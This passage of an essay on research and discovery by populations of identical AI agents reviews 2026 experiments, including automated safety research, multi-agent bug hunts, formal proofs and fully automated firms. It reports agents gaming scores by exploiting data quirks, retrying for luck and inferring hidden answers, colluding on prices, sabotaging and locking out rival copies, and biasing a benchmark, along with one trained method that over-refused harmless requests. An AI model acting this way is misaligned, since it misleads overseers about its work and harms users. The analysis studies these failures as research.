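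Copies of one model can do far worse than this. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities that are hard to know exactly. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies counted as about 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.591, so 30 of those would count as 1.65. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' estimates much closer together but did not change the error they shared.

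The models in that study were small, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem with larger ones. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as only 2.18 independent judges.

Searching for an idea differs from averaging because only one copy has to be right, as long as a test can identify it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and the vote could not show which model was right. In mathematics, a proof checker could pick out one valid proof even if the other 14 models had failed.

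Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.95. Now suppose that half of all problems need an idea the model never proposes. The 300 attempts still have a 0.95 chance on the other half, so the overall chance of success is 0.48. More copies can raise this toward one half but not above it.

Attempts by a different model could raise that limit. Suppose a second model also lacks the necessary idea for half of all problems, and its gaps are independent of the first model's. If the owner splits the same 300 attempts evenly between the two models, the chance of success rises to 0.63. Real models share many of their gaps, so the gain would usually be smaller.

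### The task and the score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's answers. It stands in for a future in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

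In the main version of the task, a weak model looked at pairs of chatbot replies and labelled the one it thought people would prefer. Some of its labels were wrong. A model about eight times larger then had to learn from these labels without seeing the right answers. The score was

(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best result − weak model's result),

where the best result is what the strong model would achieve if it learned from the right answers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best result is 80%. A training method that gets the strong model to 75% then scores 15/20, or 0.75.

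Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four published methods by hand, and their best score was 0.23. Each copy of Claude then got its own workspace, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. It could send its predictions to a server, which returned a score. The copies posted their findings on a shared forum and stored their code where the others could use it.

The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague direction but no procedure to follow. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they suggested that one copy use tools for examining a model's internal workings and that another consider giving training examples different weights.

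After five days and a combined 800 hours, the team reached a score of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour that a copy worked. In the example above, the strong model would be right 79.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% under the best human-tuned method.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the two researchers, who worked far fewer hours and adjusted existing methods instead of inventing new ones. But the copies' lead is large, and some of their successes came from approaches the researchers had expected to fail. One method scored 0.75 by discarding half the training examples, favoring those whose labels matched the labels of other examples that the strong model represented similarly. The researchers called this idea "alien". A copy could try it without asking anyone, whereas a committee might well have refused to fund it.

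### Teams with and without directions

The researchers also ran a team of nine copies without assigned directions. These copies soon settled on a few similar approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human score.

To measure how varied each team's work was, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and combining several models. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's choices at each stage. If a share p of the copies is working in a family, that family adds

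p × log₂(1/p)

to the entropy, which is measured in bits. If nine copies work in nine different families, each share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven copies work in one family and the other two work in one each, it is

7/9 × log₂(9/7) + 2 × 1/9 × log₂ 9 = 0.99 bits.

If all nine work in the same family, it is zero.

This measure can hide differences that matter. A team with five copies in one family and four in another also has an entropy of 0.99 bits, although it tries only two approaches instead of three. Two ideas in the same family may also have little in common.

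Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions, but the assigned directions prevented this in the other team. This supports the worry that identical copies will notice the same things. It also suggests a simple remedy, since a few vague sentences from the owner were enough, without prices, prizes or separate budgets. However, the researchers ran only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in their final scores may be luck.

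Both teams also used the forum, so it is unclear how much of the convergence came from shared weights and how much from reading each other's results. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studies groups of agents writing research proposals together, links the loss of variety to how the agents interact. If interaction was the main cause here, copies that worked separately for longer would have stayed more varied even without directions.

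### Ideas written in advance

During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the experiments began. Teams that worked from this pool did much worse. Too many of the ideas were similar, again mostly about self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas also sounded well founded but did not work. Copies that had to carry them out wasted computing that they would otherwise have moved to something else after the first bad results.

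Copies given a fixed sequence of steps also did worse than copies given none. Copies that could choose their own steps first tested an idea using little compute and ran the full training only if the test went well, much as Nelson had advised the Air Force to do. These findings come from development runs rather than full comparisons, but they agree with the Austrian view that a planner cannot list the useful attempts in advance.

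The researchers also compared ways of sharing results. In one version, copies searched a database of findings by keyword. In another, every finding appeared in each copy's workspace. The second worked best, because a copy that browsed the findings came across useful ones it would not have known to search for. Kirzner's carter similarly noticed the price in the second town. But each finding was new only to the copy that came across it, since another copy had already made it.

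### Gaming the score

The copies also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data. In a mathematics version of the task, for example, the most common answer was usually right, so a copy could ignore the weak model. Other copies repeated a method until they got a lucky result, or used the scores to work out some of the hidden answers.

The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the copies found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting how often the copies could submit work helped little unless the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Because the copies could use such tricks, the score was only partly an outside test.

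The tricks were also discoveries, since nobody had anticipated them. A team that is good at finding unexpected methods will probably also be good at finding unexpected faults in its test, so the owner needs better tests as the team improves.

### Using the methods elsewhere

The researchers then tested the team's best method on two kinds of data that the team had not used to develop it. The method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, about double the human score on code. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

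Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that Anthropic had released publicly. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. The result improved by half a point, which was within the margin of error. They think they may have used the method badly, and they tested only this one. But they also conclude that the copies' ideas tend to depend on features of the particular models and data the copies worked with.

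Knowledge that holds only in particular circumstances can be useful, as today's price of tin is to a trader, but the owner of this team wanted a method that would still work on models nobody had built yet.

### The August follow-up

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study. Each team of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

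The work went in rounds:

1. Before the rounds began, other agents surveyed the published research, and every copy in the team could read the survey.
2. Each copy proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.
4. The copy trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests.
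5. The result went onto a shared forum and leaderboard, and the copy started again.

The score was the geometric mean of the progress on each test, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. They also improved results on a test the copies had never seen.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the safety researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the copies' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

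The choice of tests mattered a lot. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, and received scores from only one test. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and on a third it did worse than no training.

In another run, twelve copies spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a larger model. The method with the highest score made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The researchers had expected this problem and added a check for it, so they rejected the method, even though its score was more than twice that of the best method that passed.

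The monitors also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, a copy had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After 60 hours, the best method had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The result was much better than in April's attempt to apply a method to a large model. But Sonnet 5 developed its methods on Opus 4.8 itself, so the result is not evidence that ideas found on small models now transfer better.

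### Why different starting points mattered less in August

The August teams converged even more than the undirected team in April. On sycophancy, Anthropic reports that 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. On two of the ten behaviours, though, most copies switched to a different kind of training after it began to score better.

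Scores kept rising while the methods remained narrow, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly copies explored and how well they did. This shows that a narrow team can make progress, though a broader one might have found something better. But *FML-bench* (2025) found that research agents using the same model tended to do better if they explored more widely, and *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a similar result from another test of AI research agents.

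Chen and colleagues tested breadth more directly by varying the human ideas that teams started from. The task was to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea that all five copies shared, and seven received five ideas, one for each copy.

The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits of entropy and those with one shared idea at 1.5, out of a maximum of 3. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the work, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits. The teams with no human ideas finished highest, but the differences were within the margin of error.

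This need not contradict the April result, because the two experiments gave the copies different things. In April, a direction was a vague hint that a copy could follow in many ways. The August directions were complete proposals, which each copy had to try first but could then abandon for something that scored better. The August copies had also read the same survey and could see a single ranking of everyone's methods. A newer model may also need less help.

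The August comparison had seven teams of each kind instead of one, so it is stronger evidence on the narrower question it tested. Copies that start from different points soon converge if they can all see which method is winning. The owner would have to keep enforcing the differences, as FunSearch does by separating its programs into islands.

Hiding everyone's results would hurt performance, though. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In Zollman's models, sharing less can help a community when learning is hard, but it did not help this team. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

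### Where the directions came from

In the April experiment, people supplied the research directions as nine vague hints. The hints took little effort to write, and the people who wrote them worked for the same owner, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that variety needs rival owners. But if a population of copies always needs outsiders to tell it where to look, it cannot discover much alone.

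Some evidence suggests that models are poor at varying their own ideas. Claude's pool of ideas was heavily skewed towards self-training. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that when an AI agent repeatedly made ideas for new products bolder, it also made them much more alike. The ideas were more varied when a person chose the problem and an AI proposed the solution, and most varied when people worked without AI.

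More training may not help either. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model learned from the results of running its own research ideas. It increasingly proposed simple ideas, which raised its average score but did not improve its best results.

Chen and colleagues, however, got more original work by letting a copy train a model only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web access, rated its proposal surprising enough. If the judge rejected a proposal, the copy could propose something else. The best score on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, and on power seeking it stayed at 41%. In separate simulated conversations, the more surprising method worked much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

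The researchers ran this test only once for each behaviour. Still, the copies clearly could come up with less obvious ideas, and did so when the rule excluded the obvious ones. The rule didn't require a human-set direction or a rival owner, though people had to think of it and choose how strict to make it.

A population could also assign directions to its own members. Claude sorted the April team's ideas into eleven families, so one copy could presumably list such families and assign a different one to each of the others. Wen and colleagues compared human directions with none, and tried specific ideas that Claude had written, but they do not report a team whose vague directions came from Claude. That experiment would be easy to run. Directions from Claude would spread the copies across approaches they can already name, but would not supply an idea that no copy proposes.

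The August teams without human directions also had outside help. They chose their methods after reading published research by many people who had worked separately and often competed for credit. Soviet jet designers similarly learned from foreign journals. In two runs without internet access, the best score was 29.4% with the survey of published research and 20.7% without it. Even the team without the survey did not start from nothing, because Claude was trained on human writing.

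## Large coordinated teams of AI agents

The teams of copies in Anthropic's safety research had at most twelve members. In 2026 AI companies also had dozens or hundreds of instances work together on software, biology and mathematics. Some of these groups produced knowledge nobody had before, and they are the best evidence so far that a unified AI population can make discoveries without rivals. Others failed in ways the Austrian economists might have expected.

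### A group search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using copies of one model to look for flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In the first, 45 agents received identical instructions. Each had its own virtual machine, but they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate AI agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the second, the agents worked alone, and the researchers told each one which part of the code to search.

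With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the results were:

| | Coordinated group | Separate searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |
| Where they looked | Anywhere in the projects | Core areas of the code |

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model writes, so they roughly measure work. The group did about four times as much work as the separate searchers, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core areas. If 133 were in the core areas, the group used about 200,000 tokens for each of those, even counting all its work elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in the core areas, which seems fair because the separate searchers' figure depends on only 21 flaws.

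Most of the group's lead therefore came from its larger budget and its freedom to look where flaws were easier to find. This freedom fits the Austrian argument about permission. The researchers who assigned the search areas acted as planners, and their list left out the places where the group made half of its finds. But the group could use this freedom without rivals, as long as its owner had not told it where to look.

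The separate searchers found 21 flaws. The larger group had already found only 12 of these, or 57%, and had missed the other nine. This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many flaws the group missed overall. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. If the group found 57% of all the flaws in the core areas, the 133 it found there would mean a total of about 133 / 0.57 = 233, so it missed about 100.

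The true number is probably higher. Both searches used the same model, so both would tend to find the flaws it detects easily and would miss those it never detects. An owner can therefore estimate some of what its population misses by organising the same copies in another way, but needs a different model or outside testers to learn about the rest. The count also depended heavily on the model, since a coordinated group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

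### Facts that only one copy knows

A shared memory helps a population only if its instances use what the others know. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

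Groups running the Mythos 5 model chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed at sharing knowledge rather than at using it. Agents kept quiet about their own facts or gave way once the others seemed to agree, as people on committees also do.

Four agents can easily pool their information if each writes all of it down before any gives an opinion. A million instances would produce too much to read, so each must still judge which of its facts the others need. The problem of scattered knowledge that Hayek described in 1945 therefore remains even when the instances have the same weights and the same goal.

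The agents also tended to act alike. In one group, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their shared code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, over half of the agents built one of two kinds of program. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a third test, agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117.

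This likeness is also a problem for an owner who wants an honest internal market. Earlier experiments suggested that AI sellers collude less if they cannot message each other. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same costs and instructions to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, but agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public price list.

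### Three ways to organise a game studio

The flaw searchers could work without relying on each other. To test a job in which they could not, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build an open-world fantasy game that people could play as text in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. The researchers tried three forms of organisation:

- The agents formed their own teams.
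- The instructions named the teams to form, such as programming, art direction and play-testing.
- One agent served as chief executive and assigned work to all the others.

How the agents were organised made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for human players, had confusing screens, and would have been very hard to learn. Anthropic concludes that the models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction.

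The groups differed much more in how well they worked together. With eighty agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus 4.6 group proposed 980, but most of these never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes into the game, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their work, but better coordination did not produce a good game.

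None of the three arrangements included a human player during those 12 hours. The play-testers were copies of the same model as the programmers, so they could not easily notice that the game ran at the wrong speed for people. The experiment is weak evidence about rivalry, because competing groups without customers might have made equally bad games. But it does show that changing who gives the orders does not remove the need for an outside test.

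### Copies as opponents

Identical copies can become rivals if they are given incompatible tasks. Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. When their work started to disappear, they soon assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, disguised their own, and in many cases locked the others out of the computer.

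The researchers ran this 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often after an agent realised the others were simply following different instructions.

The three copies had the same weights and one owner, but they were rivals by the full definition, because their plans could not all succeed and none needed the others' permission. Their rivalry did not improve the program, because an agent could win by shutting the others out. In markets, property law stops a firm from winning by wrecking a competitor's factory, and in Baum and Durdanovic's Hayek machine, a program could take over a puzzle only by paying for it.

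In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents came up with a better way to settle their conflict. They agreed to test which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave way to the winner. The experiment was useful but imperfect. The agent writing in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers also abandoned what their users had asked for, and nobody had checked whether those users cared most about performance.

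### 950 agents and an enzyme

The largest group consisted of about 950 Claude agents. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that they had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses and which biologists have adapted to edit genes. Together the agents worked about 20,000 hours, roughly what one person works in ten years.

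Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. In *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

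If the reply is right, two groups with different owners reached the same finding separately. That would be good evidence that a unified population can find what a rival found, and it would make the finding more credible. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents still did the searching, but people supplied more of the direction, as they did when they gave vague hints to the nine copies of Claude. Seeing the instructions the agents received would help settle this.

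Anthropic chose the area to search, and the agents probably differed mainly in which data they examined. Other scientists can check the DNA pattern against the databases, but learning what the enzymes do takes laboratory work. As of early October, the enzymes' function was unknown, so nobody knew whether the system would be as useful as CRISPR or only a curiosity.

### Checking proofs that people had already found

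Mathematics offers a much faster test. AI agents wrote three very large computer-checked proofs in the second half of 2026, but people had already done different amounts of the work:

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier human proof | 129 pages | About 15,000 pages | None complete |
| Who did the AI work | Dozens of agents | Dozens of agents | Claude, with one mathematician |
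| Time | 11 days | 24 days | About six weeks |
| Human direction | Occasional priorities | Direction by company staff | The main line of attack |

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to rewrite a proof of the theorem in Lean, which accepts no missing steps, and mathematicians had expected this to take years.

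Rivalry produced plenty of attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A prize of 100,000 gold marks, offered in 1908, attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, and somebody had to find the mistake in each. Even Wiles's first version, in 1993, contained a serious gap, which a reviewer noticed two months into the checking. With a fast proof checker, it takes much less work to allow many bad attempts.

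Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, started the Fermat project to see how far Claude could get. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng's laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements connected by proofs.

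Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. One agent can prove that it follows while two others prove B and C, and every agent can see which proofs are missing. The agents used this record of missing proofs to decide what to do next. Like a market price, it directed effort to where the project needed it, but the agents didn't buy or sell anything. They proved about 30,300 theorems this way and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

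The agents also caught each other's mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which eliminated several false statements early. On the third day, one agent showed another that its argument relied on a false claim, and the second agent changed its approach. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a step another agent had estimated would take a few days depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months.

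Copies with the same weights can therefore correct one another when one has made a slip or looked at a problem less closely, which is easier than correcting a fault they all share. In this project, Lean could also block a shared fault, because it would reject an invalid proof no matter how many agents accepted it.

The only mathematics people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a result by the mathematician Barry Mazur. But the agents followed a published version of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from other people's projects. Anthropic says the novelty is the verification, not new mathematics.

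The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures that describe symmetry. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how its staff directed dozens of agents to produce a computer-checked version. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. These errors had survived in the human literature, unlike the false statements that the Fermat agents removed early, which were the agents' own. Finding them added to what mathematicians knew, but it was search in Kirzner's terms, because checking a proof means looking for errors.

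### The Riemann hypothesis

The agents had no finished proof to follow for the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the values at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof written in Lean that also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

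In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes the work as Alpöge's, done with an internal AI model. Alpöge gives Claude a larger role in a note quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He writes that he had Claude combine two ideas from a simpler problem and led it to the right comparable situation, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He thinks one of Claude's choices, the length of a chain of mathematical transformations, is likely to astonish other mathematicians.

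Both descriptions present Claude as one partner, and neither explains how instances divided the work. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that an AI model can help find new mathematics, but weaker evidence about how to organise a million copies. A person also chose the problem and the first direction. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared Alpöge to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

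An earlier attempt came closer to a discovery nobody had requested. In August, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could not prove it but did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros satisfy it, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Like Kirzner's carter, Claude found something useful while pursuing something else, and Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request.

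The November proof also came amid rivalry. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with his proof on 16 November. The two companies had already clashed over the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about these equations. Scientific American reported an allegation by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

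Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) also describes an unfinished 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI.

We cannot tell from the Riemann proof what one population would have found in isolation. OpenAI's October result may have supplied an idea, and the race may have encouraged both companies to spend more. But Alpöge learned of the result from a public announcement, and two teams with the same owner could share such a result sooner. Rivals who suspect each other of borrowing methods have a reason to withhold their results.

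### Independent checkers

Anthropic could not decide for itself whether the Riemann proof was valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the checks that outsiders made within about a day:

1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
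3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a slightly different one.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run many of these checks. The checkers apply fixed rules and anyone can rerun them, so the results do not depend on Claude's judgment. One of them checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

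Several different checkers are safer than one for the same reason that varied models are safer than copies. If three checkers each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting a proof, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a million. With three copies of one checker, the chance would stay at 1% because they would share the same bug.

Two of the checkers also come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains how he came to write one of them, con-leche. AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might use a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless told to. He was on leave before the birth of his first child, and having no particular assignment encouraged him to try more experimental ideas.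 The test for the Riemann proof thus depended partly on someone who was free to work on what he liked and was not competing for customers.

### What a proof checker cannot test

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly. In the work on Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, the agents knew the goal, and a program could check whether they had reached it. They had a route to follow for Fermat's Last Theorem but had to find one for the Riemann hypothesis.

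It could not tell whether the Riemann proof was what mathematicians wanted. Most of them already believed the hypothesis. Williams recounts that Tao said in March that they valued such problems partly because a solution would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof may well contain one, but mathematicians have to understand it to find out. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof did not answer the question "why?" at all.

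An owner could ask copies of Claude for many shorter explanations and see which ones mathematicians found helpful. This would be slower than running Lean, but it would test the explanations in a way the copies could not. The fantasy games also needed human testers. Nobody could write a program in advance to recognise a game people would enjoy, because players often find out what they enjoy by playing. A better trial would let people try each version as the agents built it, and show the agents which versions people kept playing.

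## The fully automated firm

Each AI agent in these experiments did a single job for a company that people ran. In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined a company in which AI copies did everything, including management. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work. The essay assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. Patel was 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will operate.

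### Copying, merging and selection

A company that wants a second brilliant engineer today has to find, hire and train one, but the company Patel describes would copy the one it had, including know-how that nobody could write down. If training an AI engineer to the highest standard cost $50 million, the cost per copy would be $5 million with ten copies and $500 with 100,000. The company could also copy a whole successful team for a thousand projects. Patel suggests replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, so that every product would follow one vision.

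A central model would also send out specialised copies, then absorb what they learned by reading summaries, sharing internal representations or changing its own weights. Patel thinks it might make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year running this model, which could, for example, simulate how regulators would respond to a takeover.

Patel expects such a company to be very inventive. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that societies innovate more when information flows easily among many minds. But the people in those societies had led different lives. Anthropic's teams of Claude copies soon converged on whichever method was winning, and merging could speed this up. Patel's specialised copies would differ more than the Claude copies did, though the central model would presumably choose their specialities.

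The third advantage is that whole firms could evolve. Evolution needs things that vary, reproduce and survive at different rates. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen argues that human firms vary and go bankrupt but cannot reproduce, because they consist of people. A new subsidiary may have none of its parent's strengths. Branwen thinks the average company is little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, apart from gains from new technology.

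An AI firm could make an exact copy of itself. Suppose one such firm has 1% of a market and grows by 20% a year, while its competitors grow by 2%. If copying lets it keep this advantage as it expands, it will have about 57% of the market after 30 years. Patel's proposal therefore still relies on rivalry between firms, although it removes rivalry inside the firm.

### Why the firm would grow

That rivalry might not last. The economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets allocate resources so well. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier, negotiating and dealing with broken promises. A firm avoids these costs by giving orders to its own staff, but managing them has costs too, so the firm grows until doing one more job itself would cost more than paying somebody else.

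Suppose a carmaker can buy a seat for 100, plus 8 for bargaining and checking the quality. Making the seat would also cost 100, plus 12 for extra management, so the carmaker buys it. If AI reduces the management cost to 3, the carmaker will make its own seats. But if AI also reduces the cost of bargaining and checking to 2, the carmaker will keep buying them.

Patel expects costs inside firms to fall so much that firms will probably become much larger. Exact copies could exchange their internal representations directly, without the losses that come from putting thoughts into words. This is a good reason to expect larger firms, but not necessarily a single one, since two separate companies could also run copies of the same model. Patel does not think one giant firm is inevitable, and his main reason comes from Branwen.

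### A fast planner and a slow test

Branwen describes a market as a weighing machine. It compares offers, but somebody has to think of them. A cleaning contractor may win its work in a market, but it does not hold an auction to decide which cleaner mops which floor. Much of the thinking in a market economy therefore happens inside organisations that plan, and their planning keeps improving. Large companies now routinely solve scheduling problems with millions of variables.

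However, a planner can efficiently pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a film-streaming company judges its decisions by how many hours each subscriber watches. A new design raises this by 10%, but annoys enough people that 2% of subscribers leave every month. After a year, hours per subscriber still look excellent, but subscription income has fallen by more than a fifth.

Losses would eventually expose the mistake, but they provide very little information. A company makes billions of decisions, and bankruptcy shows only that together they failed. Nobody can tell from it whether the cause was the design, the accountant or the location of the head office. Bankruptcies are informative only across many companies, where good decisions will be more common among the survivors.

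A planner learns far faster when it builds a model of its surroundings. Branwen compares programs that learn to balance a pole on a moving cart. One that models the cart and pole can succeed after about ten attempts, while some that learn only from rewards still struggle after 10,000. But that method requires too much computation on much more complex problems, and a planner that relies on a model can make serious mistakes if the model is wrong.

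Branwen's solution is to combine a fast inner process that does most of the learning with a slow outer test that corrects it. In 2018 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 AI players this way in a team game of capturing flags. During each game, players learned from points for actions such as taking a flag. These points came often but were only loosely related to winning. After each set of matches, the researchers' system replaced players whose teams won less with altered copies of players whose teams won more. The alterations also changed how many points each player received for different actions, so the outer test gradually corrected the inner process.

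Branwen thinks pain does the same for people. Someone may plan to keep running on an injured leg, but pain makes them take the injury into account. Researchers once made gloves and socks that warned patients who could not feel pain, such as people with leprosy. The patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients turned the system off, did the dangerous thing and turned it on again. A test is therefore weak if the planner can switch it off, which matters for any owner who sets tests for its own AI instances.

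This is a strong argument that even an owner with superb planners needs an outside test, but it gives weaker support to the claim that bankruptcy produces discoveries. By Branwen's account, centuries of bankruptcies have done little to improve companies, and a large company may take decades to fail. Bankruptcies mostly stop mistakes from growing without limit.

### What would correct the only firm

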